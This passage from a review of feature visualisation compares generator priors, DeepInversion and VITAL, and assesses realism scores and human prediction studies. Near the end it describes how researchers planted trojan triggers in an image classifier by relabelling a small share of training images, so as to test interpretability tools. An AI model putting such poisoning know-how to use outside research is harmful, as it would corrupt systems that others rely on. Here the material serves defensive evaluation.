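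Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond mainly to local motifs and not to whole objects. Their measurements support this only weakly. They mapped which parts of each image predicted the neuron's response and compared the maps from the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for maps from the same site and 0.004 for maps from different sites. They also compared the images using the activations of an artificial network. The average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for mismatched pairs, a gap of about a fifth of the typical spread. The images from the two generators therefore share some content, but the similarity is slight and may be hard to see.

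In the same comparison on units of artificial networks, the usual subject of feature visualisation, DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, including the last, whose units stand for object classes. BigGAN, the more realistic generator, missed images that excited these units more.

The two generators differ in architecture, training objective and code size, among other things, and Wang and Ponce say they can't tell which difference matters. In John's (2026) article about the study, *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang compares the neuron and generator to a patron and an artist who speak different languages. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators to avoid over-interpreting the tendencies of any one.

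### Measuring what a generator omits

Wang and Ponce also tested how well each generator could reproduce random photographs, with no neuron involved. DeePSim reproduced them much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to draw an object whatever the target was. BigGAN did far better on FID, which compares whole sets of images, scoring 10 against DeePSim's 197 (lower is better). A generator's images can therefore look more like photographs overall even if it can reproduce fewer photographs. For feature visualisation, the range of images a generator can produce matters at least as much as their realism.

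Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for the missing content directly. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A segmentation network assigned every pixel in 10,000 generated bedrooms and 10,000 real ones to one of 336 object classes. They then compared the area that each class covered, and summed up the differences in a distance similar to FID:

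| Generator | Distance from real bedrooms |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |

Even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. A generator trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences.

These averages show that a class is rare, but not what happens to it in a particular picture. To find out, Bau and colleagues searched for the closest copy the generator could make of each of a set of real photographs. Searching over the code fails for large generators, so they searched over the activations of an early layer instead. The later layers can draw every image the whole generator can, so anything they can't draw is also beyond the whole generator. The search recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that gaps in the copies of photographs came from the generator, not the search.

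The generators left large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence out of the copies, drawing the scene as if they had never been there. If a researcher visualised a person detector or a stripe detector through the church generator, the picture would show a clean church, with no distortion to suggest that anything was missing.

This evidence covers GANs trained on a single type of scene. DGN-AM's generator was trained to reproduce each photograph in its training set, which penalised omissions, and Stable Diffusion learned from a much wider range of pictures. Both probably omit less than these GANs, but Bau and colleagues tested neither.

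### Convincing pictures from no information

Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from brain scans have run into the same problem. Their methods translate brain activity into features and pass those to a generator. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) tested the generator by itself by giving it the true features of the target image, which a perfect translation would produce. The generator should then recover the original image. But methods guided by text features, most of which use diffusion models, returned images with a similar meaning that did not look like the original.

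*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of this field, adds that methods which match image features directly do pass the test. More troublingly, it reports that researchers obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best output. A strong generator needs very little information to produce a persuasive picture, and choosing the best of many attempts supplies it. DGN-AM's developers also picked their settings by how good the images looked, although they did so for the method as a whole and not for each picture.

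Both checks would also work for feature visualisation. A researcher could take the photographs that excite a unit most, reconstruct them with the generator, and measure how much of the activation remains. A large drop would mean that the generator can't produce what the unit responds to. For the randomised control, the researcher could shuffle the unit's incoming weights and run the method again. If the pictures were just as coherent, their coherence would be no evidence about the unit.

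DGN-AM's study of networks at different stages of training comes close to this control. Picture quality partly indicated a network's accuracy on new photographs, which would not happen if the generator alone determined the pictures.

### Every regulariser adds something

Defenders of generators can answer that no method is free of outside influence. Fel and colleagues are too generous when they write that frequency penalties and random transformations give faithful images because these methods depend only on the model under study. A total-variation penalty can erase a stripe pattern, and a CPPN adds curved, glowing bands. Their own method, MACO, takes its Fourier magnitudes from ImageNet photographs. *Feature Visualization* reports that its diversity term, which rewards several images for differing, can make unrelated eyes appear.

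The methods differ greatly in how much they add, and this is visible in the images they produce without guidance from a unit. With a total-variation penalty alone, the best image is flat. The CPPN in the 2018 notebook starts as uniform grey, while MACO starts as clutter with the spectrum of a photograph. In the PIT session with the brown surface and the bird, DeePSim began with shapeless textures and BigGAN with something like an alpaca.

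The objection applies more strongly to some generators than to others. DeePSim is closer to the hand-written methods than BigGAN is, and Stable Diffusion draws a complete scene from any prompt. DGN-AM's altered-image tests therefore can't be used to support methods based on diffusion models. A generator that leaves a quartered bird in quarters is a fairly weak prior, and a stronger one might reassemble the bird.

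Hand-written regularisers also add the same kind of thing for every unit, so someone who has looked at twenty CPPN images learns to discount the glowing bands. A learned generator adds a mane to a zebra and may add a lawn to a mower, so a viewer has no constant addition to discount. The reply doesn't remove this difference, which I think is the core of the objection.

Generators aren't always necessary, either. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimised images for small regions of human visual cortex using networks that predict brain responses but do not generate images. The results were interpretable and matched what was already known about those regions. The method still depends on trained networks, but they don't supply ready-made scenes.

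### Unrealistic images mislead too

Unconstrained activation maximisation finds patterns that excite a unit but don't occur in real life, which *Feature Visualization* calls a kind of cheating. Görgün and colleagues, who make the transparency objection themselves, say that images made without generators also contain irrelevant features, which have made those images less faithful.

They give the example of a unit for a bird's beak. Grass has nothing to do with beaks, but birds often stand on it, so channels that respond to grass may be active alongside the beak unit. Ordinary activation maximisation does nothing to discourage this, so grass can appear in the image. This correlation comes from the network under study, so grass in a picture is ambiguous even when no generator was involved, though a generator adds another possible source.

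Both kinds of image can therefore mislead. A viewer can usually see that something is wrong with an image full of static, whereas a sharp picture of a zebra looks like a complete explanation. However, the optimised image that suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads was also persuasive and wrong, and it was made without a generator. Real photographs can mislead too. As Wang says in John's article, calling a neuron that responds to a cat a "cat neuron" can be a trap.

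### Testing the picture on real photographs

The most practical reply is to treat a generated image as a hypothesis. Its origin doesn't matter if it passes a test that doesn't involve the generator.

Augustin and colleagues did this with DiG-IN, for the mistakes of a CLIP classifier. The classifier compares an image with the names of the ImageNet classes and picks the closest. They generated images that CLIP assigned to a class with high confidence while an ordinary ImageNet classifier, ConvNeXt, did not. The images suggested that CLIP responds to parts of a class's name:

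| Class | What the generated image showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | A waffle |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space |

They then searched LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web, for real images that fitted these descriptions, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. The search found many confirming images for the bridge and the spoon. The evidence was weaker for the waffle iron, because ConvNeXt was also confident about some waffles and so shared CLIP's mistake, and for the space bar, because the search returned only a few images that fitted.

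The evidence is strongest for the bridge example. CLIP labelled 14% of the ImageNet validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. Augustin and colleagues edited misclassified photographs until CLIP labelled them correctly, and the results suggest that CLIP separates the two classes by the shape of the arch. Replacing ConvNeXt with a vision transformer led to much the same images, so the errors did not depend on ConvNeXt.

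They also maximised a direction in a classifier's last hidden layer that earlier work had linked to great white sharks, starting from pictures of other things, including a fireboat and an alligator. The edit changed the surface of the water, and the classifier then predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. Stable Diffusion drew the water, but the prediction came from the classifier. This shows that the new water was enough to cause the mistake, but not which property of the water mattered.

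These checks answer much of the objection for the cases they cover. But Augustin and colleagues applied the LAION search to class errors, not to their pictures of hidden units, where the objection matters most. LAION-5B is also not independent of the generator, because Stable Diffusion learned from images of the same origin. Something rare in that collection would be hard for Stable Diffusion to generate and hard for the search to find.

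Testing on real photographs can even support the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the reader of the zebra picture measures the stripe detector on photographs of real zebras. It scores about 7 on every one, so the label "zebra detector" seems safe. Only images that separate the two explanations, such as striped curtains and plain horses, would expose the error. The test has to include images that should score low if the label is right, and it is hard to tell from a realistic picture which images those are.

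One limitation of the method is that Stable Diffusion can draw the wrong thing if it doesn't associate a class name with the right object. In one edit, the target was the Clumber, a breed of spaniel, but Stable Diffusion drew a person. The optimisation restored the background but never produced the dog. Augustin and colleagues, who list this among several limitations, explain that with few steps the search may not get from the starting text to an object that Stable Diffusion doesn't associate with that text.

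They also acknowledge that the method may miss a weakness in a classifier if Stable Diffusion can't draw the images that trigger it. They did not encounter such a case in their evaluations, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because an image that Stable Diffusion can't draw would never have appeared among their results.

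## Matching real-image statistics without a generator

A program can make a visualisation more realistic without a second network such as Stable Diffusion. It records the activations that real photographs produce inside the network under study, then changes the image until its activations are similar.

### Statistics already stored in the network

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepInversion, which synthesises images for training a new network to copy an existing one without the original photographs. The method uses activation statistics that the existing network stored during its own training. Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel's activations and divide the result by their standard deviation. During training, each layer keeps a running average of every channel's mean and variance,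 for use when the network later processes new images. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 such channels, so it stores 53,120 numbers that summarise how 1.3 million training photographs activated it.

DeepInversion starts from noise and minimises the classification error for the target class, plus total-variation and L2 penalties, plus a new term:

R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖

Here μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the channel means and variances that the generated images produce in layer l, and m_l and v_l are the stored values. Yin and colleagues assume that the activations follow a normal distribution, which a mean and a variance describe completely.

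Yin and colleagues tested the new term by generating images from a ResNet-50 and giving them to other ImageNet classifiers. Adding the term raised the share of images in which ResNet-18 recognised the intended class from 28.0% to 94.4%, and the share for VGG-11 from 6.7% to 80.1%. They also trained a new ResNet-50 on 140,000 of these images and no other data. It classified 73.8% of real photographs correctly, compared with 77.3% for the original.

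The stored statistics are a suitable source of realism for explaining the network, because the network uses them in every prediction. They are also the same for every class, so whatever distinguishes an "orange" from a "lemon" has to come from the class score. But they can still affect the overall look of the images. Yin and colleagues note that their images have similar colours and simplified backgrounds, such as plain green for grass. They suspect that the cause is either the classifier retaining only what it needs or the shared random starting point. Matching every image to the same statistics could also have this effect.

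Those averages describe the whole training set, and no single photograph fits them. A balloon, for example, activates the fur channels much less than the average training image does. DeepInversion therefore computes the means and variances over a batch of generated images, so an image of a dog can offset one of a balloon. Görgün and colleagues found that CLIP picked the right class name for 29.9% of images generated in batches of 64, but for only 4.7% of images generated alone. So the image for one class depends partly on what else is in the batch.

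The 29.9% is also far below the 80% to 94% that Yin and colleagues measured with other classifiers. The settings differed, but those classifiers were all trained on ImageNet, so they may share tendencies that CLIP lacks.

DeepInversion works only on networks with batch normalisation, which excludes most vision transformers. Yin and colleagues designed it for class scores, not hidden units.

### Matching the whole list of activations

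Two images can be obviously different and still give a channel the same mean and variance. Suppose a channel detects eyes at four positions. A photograph with one eye might give the activations 1, 1, 2 and 6, and a generated image with two eyes might give 4, 1, 5 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 4.25, so DeepInversion's penalty is zero for this channel.

Görgün and colleagues found that real activations often don't follow a normal distribution, so their method, VITAL, compares all the values. Suppose there are two reference photographs, with activations (1, 5, 1, 1) and (7, 1, 1, 3). The program sorts each list from low to high, which gives (1, 1, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 3, 7), and averages them place by place to get (1, 1, 2, 6). It then pairs these values with those of the generated image by rank:

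| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Rank, lowest first | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Target of the same rank | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is the average of the last row, 1.5. Gradient descent lowers the 4 and raises the 5, so the weaker eye fades and the stronger one becomes clearer. This is how VITAL discourages the repetition that spoils many other optimised images. Because sorting discards the positions, the loss for this channel doesn't depend on where the eye appears.

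The program does this for every channel in several layers and minimises

Σ_l (sorted difference in layer l) + α₁ · TV(x) + α₂ · ‖x‖

For hidden units, α₁ and α₂ are only 3 × 10⁻⁶, because the two penalties just remove leftover noise. The program also jitters the image at each step and adds a transparency map like MACO's. None of the terms in the loss is the unit's activation, so VITAL doesn't perform activation maximisation.

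VITAL chooses its reference photographs according to the unit being visualised. For a class, it uses 50 random training images with that label. For a hidden unit, it cuts the training images into patches, measures how strongly each patch activates the unit on average, and keeps the 50 strongest patches, each from a different image.

Görgün and colleagues got colours and textures when they matched only an early stage of ResNet50. Later stages gave shapes but also more high-frequency noise, so they match all five. They set the stage weights separately for each network, which makes it risky to compare images from different networks. For example, the last stage has a weight of 100 for DenseNet121 and 0.1 for the vision transformer ViT-L-32. A class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and a hidden unit takes two to three minutes.

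### Removing the background

If the image patches that activate an ear detector also show grass behind the ears, matching their activations would reproduce the grass too. VITAL addresses this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the unit's activation back through the layers and gives each earlier activation a share according to its contribution.

The program multiplies every activation by its relevance before sorting. If an ear channel and a grass channel both have an activation of 6, but their relevances are 0.5 and 0, the products are 3 and 0. If grass is also irrelevant to the unit in the generated image, the grass channel's product is 0 however much grass the image contains, so adding grass doesn't lower the loss.

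This restores some of the separation between what causes an activation and what only occurs alongside it, which was the original appeal of optimisation. It also makes the image depend on LRP, which estimates contributions by its own rules. If LRP wrongly assigns relevance to the grass, the grass will reappear in the image.

VITAL normally leaves relevance out for class units. When Görgün and colleagues included it for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed the cap and the spore colour but not the whole mushroom. They describe the choice as a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the network uses. By their account, the standard class pictures are therefore less faithful to the network, and the class scores below are based on those pictures.

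### Automatic scores on five networks

Görgün and colleagues generated images for every ImageNet class from five networks and asked CLIP to choose among the 1,000 class names. Their baselines included plug-in inversion, a 2022 method that relies on data augmentation. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP's first choice was right:

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | DeepInversion | Plug-in inversion | MACO | Fourier |
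|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 17.5 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | – | 2.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | – | 15.7 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | – | 38.5 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

VITAL leads by a wide margin on every network, and people also rated its images as easier to understand. On ViT-L-16 it beats real photographs. It can do so because it averages 50 photographs, while any single one may show its subject from an odd angle or half hidden. The score rewards typical images of a class, and CLIP has no information about what the unit responds to.

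A more direct check is to classify the images with ResNet50, the network under study. It assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, against 100% for DeepInversion, 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. VITAL's result is more impressive than DeepInversion's because DeepInversion optimises the class score and VITAL does not.

MACO's low score is surprising, though, because Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised, on average, 91% of the images MACO made from a ResNetV2. Here, ResNet50 recognised fewer than a third of the MACO images made to excite its own class units. The networks and settings differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but MACO may perform better than this comparison shows.

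VITAL's lead on FID comes partly from what it optimises. On ResNet50 it scored 58.8, compared with 360.7 for MACO (lower is better). Görgün and colleagues compute FID from ResNet50's second-to-last layer, which contains the average of each channel in the last matched stage, and matching a channel's sorted values also matches its average. The images from ViT-L-16 give a fairer test, because VITAL matched the transformer's activations and not ResNet50's. On these, VITAL scored 128.0 and MACO 371.5, so most of the lead remains. DeepInversion scored better than VITAL on ResNet50, at 35.8, although CLIP recognised less than half as many of its images as of VITAL's.

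For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations produced by generated images with those of the 50 real images that excite each unit most. Over 90 units of ResNet50, the proportion of comparisons in which a generated image excited the unit more than a real one (the AUC) was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's images therefore excite these units about as strongly as the best photographs do. The low scores of the other two methods are odd, because both are designed to maximise activation. MACO's crops and noise lower the activation it reaches, but the settings may also have been poor.

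### How much comes from the reference images

When VITAL draws a class, the weights of the class unit play no part in the loss, because the five ResNet50 stages it matches all come before the final layer. If someone swapped the final-layer weights for "agaric" and "zebra", the agaric unit would respond to zebras, but VITAL would still draw a mushroom for it, because the label "agaric" would still select photographs of mushrooms. Activation maximisation would draw something zebra-like.

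The swap would reduce classification accuracy for these two classes to about zero, so the 99.9% result does show that the class units respond to the pictures. But most ordinary photographs of a mushroom also pass the classification check, and a random one would not explain the unit.

Experiments with the reference set show how much of the recognisability comes from the photographs. Görgün and colleagues added images from outside the class to the references for ResNet50:

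| References | ResNet50 recognises the class (%) | CLIP names the class (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training images of the class | 99.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |
| With 5 outside images | 100.0 | 61.0 | 72.7 |
| With 10 outside images | 99.8 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| With 20 outside images | 99.9 | 47.3 | 113.3 |

The network and the unit were the same in every row, and the network's own classification results hardly changed, so the 19-point drop in CLIP's score can only come from the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues chose the references at random, the visualisations became incoherent and uninformative. They report this only as a preliminary finding, but it follows from the method, since the class has no influence on the loss when the photographs are random.

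Görgün and colleagues interpret the same table as evidence of stability, with some justification. Even with 20 outside images, CLIP recognised more of VITAL's pictures than of DeepInversion's. The references can also be photographs the network didn't train on, and with test images CLIP's score was 61.6%. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, CLIP recognised 78.3% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 85.5% of real images and 11.4% of Fourier ones.

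A few references are enough. CLIP's score was 57.6% with five and levelled off at about 50 references. FID worsened as the number grew, from 40.3 with five references to 59.3 with 100. This may be because averages over larger samples are more similar, so the pictures vary less.

The objection to learned generators also applies to VITAL, in a different form. VITAL's outside influence is easier to check, because anyone can look at its 50 references, replace them and run the method again, whereas a generator holds the influence of a million photographs in weights that nobody can read. But the influence is also stronger, because a generator's weights are the same for every unit. DGN-AM draws a bee for the class "bee" only if the gradient leads it there, while VITAL is given photographs of bees as references. The closest precedent is Wei and colleagues' patch term, but VITAL takes far more from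 its references.

Much of VITAL's lead over DeepInversion may also come from class information already in the photographs whose statistics it matches. VITAL's 66.6% measures how well it preserves that information. DeepInversion's stored statistics contain nothing specific to a class, so its 29.9% had to come from the class score.

Pictures of hidden units are more plausible as explanations of the network, because the unit's activations select the patches and the relevance scores are computed starting from the unit. A researcher could instead look at the 50 patches with a heat map over each one, which would give nearly the same evidence along with the detail that averaging removes. VITAL condenses this evidence into one picture, which is convenient when there are many units to examine.

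Görgün and colleagues use this to draw the three channels in ResNet50's last hidden layer that matter most for a class. For "zebra" they got stripes and fur texture. For "pineapple", they interpret channels that respond to groups of fruit as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs show pineapples in groups. The relevance scores support that interpretation by linking the channels to the class. The pictures only show what the channels respond to, which the patches would also have shown.

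### Where the pictures fail

VITAL works poorly on complex scenes. People found its ResNet50 images for "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance" hard to interpret. The Persian cat from ResNet50 and the husky from ViT-L-32 had unrealistic structure, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to the matching loss discarding local detail. Some classes from ViT-L-32, such as "scorpion" and "water snake", were not clearly visible. In their conference slides, Görgün and colleagues add that the images sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly for non-rigid objects.

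Sorting probably explains part of this. The program matches each channel separately and ignores positions, so the loss doesn't directly require the eye channel to respond near the nose channel. Deep layers restore some of the arrangement, because each activation there depends on much of the image, but a bent animal has fewer fixed arrangements for those layers to encode.

### A critique from 2026

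Zhou and colleagues, who proposed EnergyDPS, group VITAL with activation maximisation. They object to such methods because the image with the highest activation can be far from typical. This objection doesn't apply well to VITAL, since VITAL doesn't maximise anything.

Zhou and colleagues also criticise searches that keep only the top images from a dataset. This point applies better to VITAL, because its hidden-unit references come from such a search. When strong activations are rare, most of the images kept have activations barely above the cut-off, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them and seem to change the feature's meaning. They measured the effect on a toy problem, using a distance between collections that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A small change in the target activation altered the collection by 0.035 with a hard cut-off and by 0.019 with gradual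 weighting.

Averaging the references can also create a target that matches none of them. Suppose half of a unit's patches show dogs, where a nose channel peaks at 8, and half show flowers, where it stays at 0. The averaged list peaks at 4, so the program optimises the image towards a half-strength nose.

For units that respond to unrelated concepts, Görgün and colleagues sort 1,000 patches into groups of similar ones and produce an image for each group. The images for one ResNet50 channel showed a burrito and a dog's body, and those for another showed a submarine, a lotion bottle and a bulbul (a songbird). MACO's images strongly activated the same channels but did not separate these concepts. The number of groups is another choice that affects what the viewer sees.

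EnergyDPS relies on a diffusion model, so it brings back a learned generator. Görgün and colleagues also regard diffusion models as a promising route to photorealism, if further research can stop them from adding their own artefacts. EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than methods that optimise an image directly. Zhou and colleagues did not compare EnergyDPS with VITAL, so their experiments don't show which explains a hidden unit better.

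## Whether the images help people predict the network

The most direct test of a feature visualisation is to show someone the image and then ask them to predict how strongly the unit will respond to a different one, but few studies do this. Most comparisons of regularisers measure how natural the images look or ask people how clear they are, and neither shows whether the viewer has learned anything true about the network.

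### What realism scores leave out

FID, the most common realism score, compares the activations that two sets of images produce in one of a classifier's last layers. If that layer had a single unit, FID would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m is the average activation over each set and s is its standard deviation. The full version does the same for all the layer's units together, including the correlations between them.

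The FID formula does not include the unit that the images are supposed to explain. A method that ignored the network and returned a random photograph of each class would get an FID near zero, the best possible score, without showing what the network responds to. Any prior that makes images more like photographs improves the score whether or not it improves the explanation, and learned generators have the strongest effect of this kind. Fel and colleagues, whose own method did well on FID, accept that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

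The ranking can also depend on which classifier supplies the activations. Görgün and colleagues computed FID once with ResNet50 and once with the network under study:

| Network under study | Method | FID with ResNet50 | FID with the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 79.4 | 0.27 |
| | DeepInversion | 93.3 | 0.20 |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 280.8 | 2,318.9 |
| | Fourier | 331.9 | 1,983.1 |

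In both pairs, the better method under one classifier is the worse one under the other.

Automatic scores can also conflict with people's impressions of the images. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, but every automatic score for ResNet50 got worse at the larger size. The share of images in which the network recognised the intended class fell from 29.4% to 2.1%, and FID rose from 360.7 to 494.6. They treat their impression as subjective, and it may be, but the scores are no more reliable as a measure of what a person learns.

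### Photographs against optimised images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of prediction in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly excite a unit and judged which new photographs would also excite it. Dataset examples helped them more than images optimised with the 2017 Fourier recipe. Fel and colleagues suggest this was because the optimised images were too unrealistic and people had to use them in isolation.

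The task also favours dataset examples. If a unit responds to branches and its top photographs all show birds on branches, a participant who wrongly concludes that it detects birds will still usually pick the right photograph, because new photographs of birds often contain branches too. The task therefore doesn't penalise participants for confusing a cause with something that accompanies it, which is the mistake optimised images are supposed to prevent.

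Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which copy would excite the unit more. If the photograph showed a bird on a branch, one copy might hide the bird and the other the branch. The copies are otherwise identical, so participants have to know which part matters to the unit. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites both studies as having questioned the usefulness of feature visualisations.

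### MACO, the Fourier method and no image at all

Fel and colleagues used the covered-photograph task to test MACO, which fixes the height of each wave in the image and optimises only the phases. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance. Each of the remaining 174 saw the two photographs beside either Fourier images, MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, or a blank space. Each person answered 57 questions, one for each of 19 class outputs, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "hot dog", in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer).

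In the original design, one square goes where it lowers the activation most, and the other goes where the activation stays highest. In a pilot with 42 people, the second square often landed on the background, and people in the blank condition, who saw no visualisation, still got 83% right. Fel and colleagues therefore put the second square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

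They report the results as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds of a right answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without map, against no image | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with map, against no image | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without map, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with map, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |

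All four differences were statistically significant. The Fourier images were not significantly better than no image, but the table implies a gain of about 0.26 for them, so they may have helped by an amount too small for the study to detect reliably. If people got 60% right with no image, for example, these figures would correspond to about 66% with Fourier images and 75% to 79% with MACO. The transparency map made no significant difference. The vision transformer was clearly harder to predict than the other two networks.

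This study is the best evidence that a better regulariser can help people, because it includes a condition without images and tests prediction. But a class output is an easy unit to explain. Someone who recognises broccoli in the visualisation can choose the photograph in which the broccoli is visible, without learning whether the network uses its colour, texture or outline. The written word "broccoli" might have helped just as much, but the study didn't test that. The task therefore favours images that identify the class, which MACO's images evidently did better than Fourier images. The study didn't cover hidden units, which have no name to recognise.

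### How people judged VITAL

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to judge images from VITAL, which matches the activations of reference photographs, and from competing methods. The study had three parts:

1. Given a class name, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each image reflected it.
2. Given real image patches that strongly excite a hidden unit, they rated how well VITAL's and MACO's images for that unit reflected the patches.
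3. Given only an image of a class, they described it in a word or short phrase. A text encoder then measured how close the description was to the true class name.

In the first two parts, VITAL got roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, the median similarity between the answers and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the others. The 5th percentile was about 0.5 for VITAL and about 0.25 for the others.

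None of the three parts tests whether participants can predict what the network will do. In the first, an image scores well if it resembles something the participant already has in mind, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. The second is close to circular, since VITAL builds its image from patches that strongly excite the unit and participants then compared the image with patches of the same kind. The third is the hardest and most informative, because nothing gives the answer away. But participants still had to identify what the image depicts, and VITAL's class images depict the class partly because their references are photographs with that label.

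Their second study does. Forty-two people took a version of the covered-photograph task for ResNet50:

| Method | Class outputs, % correct | Hidden units, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 95.2 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | – |
| MACO | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Fourier | 90.5 | 87.3 |

These differences are small in absolute terms. The class percentages correspond to 42, 42, 39 and 38 right answers out of 42. The hidden-unit percentages fit 120 right answers out of 126 with VITAL, 112 with MACO and 110 with the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues do at least test hidden units as well as classes, but they report no condition without visualisations, which makes the high percentages hard to interpret. If the covered photographs were as easy as those in Fel and colleagues' pilot, people might have got more than 80% right with no visualisation.

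### Features planted on purpose

Researchers can score the occlusion task using only the network's activations. But nobody knows everything an ordinary unit detects, so it is hard to tell whether an image has left something out. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training a ResNet-50 to make specific mistakes, called trojans, whenever a chosen feature appeared. Because they knew the feature in advance, they could test whether visualisations helped people find it.

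There were 12 planted features, in three groups:

- Four were small patches pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji, which made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole photograph.
- Four were ordinary objects that already appeared in photographs. A fork, for example, made the network answer "cicada".

Casper and colleagues planted each patch or style by altering and relabelling about one in every 3,000 training images. They planted each object by relabelling photographs that already contained it, about one in 1,500, without altering the images. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patches and styles caused the planted mistake at least 82% of the time, and the objects did so 31% to 43% of the time.

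They compared nine methods. Four were feature visualisations, made with either Fourier coordinates or a pixel-coordinate network (CPPN). These showed either the output unit of the wrong answer or the ten units in the layer before it that raised that answer most. The other methods searched for something that would cause the mistake:

- TABOR, a security tool, looks for a small disturbance, with penalties on its size.
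- The adversarial-patch method optimises a patch under random transformations and a total-variation penalty, pasting it into many photographs.
- One generator method changes the internal activations of BigGAN so that it draws an effective patch. A second adjusts BigGAN's weights.
- SNAFUE takes patches from the first generator method, then finds real image patches that produce similar activations in the network.

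For each method, 100 people saw ten images per planted feature and chose the feature from eight options. Random guessing gives 12.5%. The table averages their results by group:

| Method | Patches (%) | Styles (%) | Objects (%) | All 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, output unit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier, hidden units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| CPPN, output unit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| CPPN, hidden units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
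| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| BigGAN, changed activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| BigGAN, changed weights | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The Fourier method did no better than guessing, which agrees with the weak result in Fel and colleagues' study. The CPPN did three times as well on the same output units, although both methods maximised the same activation. This is probably because a CPPN can hardly produce fine noise, and the planted features were simple, recognisable shapes.

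The two versions of BigGAN beat the CPPN only on the ordinary objects, where they scored 80% and 71% against its 45%. On the patches, the CPPN beat both. This is roughly what one would expect if BigGAN helps because it was trained on photographs, which include forks and sandwiches but not usually a green star pasted onto a wallet.

CPPN images of hidden units were less helpful than those of output units. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a planted feature from a pattern across several units, and that visualising units one by one adds distracting features that have little to do with the mistake. This is a problem for feature visualisation, which is mainly used to explain hidden units.

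### Misleading images and the choice of method

Some results were worse than guessing, which the averages don't show. With the CPPN, none of 100 people identified elephant skin. If they had all guessed at random, the chance of this would have been less than one in 500,000, so the images must have led people towards a wrong option.

The two BigGAN methods also disagreed strongly about the fork. When Casper and colleagues changed the generator's activations, 98% of people chose the fork, compared with 1% when they changed its weights. For the strawberry patch, changing the weights worked better, with 69% choosing correctly compared with 10% for activations. Both methods started from the same kind of generator, so knowing which prior produced an image isn't enough to tell whether the image is right, and someone who didn't know the correct answer would have had no way to choose between the two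 sets of images.

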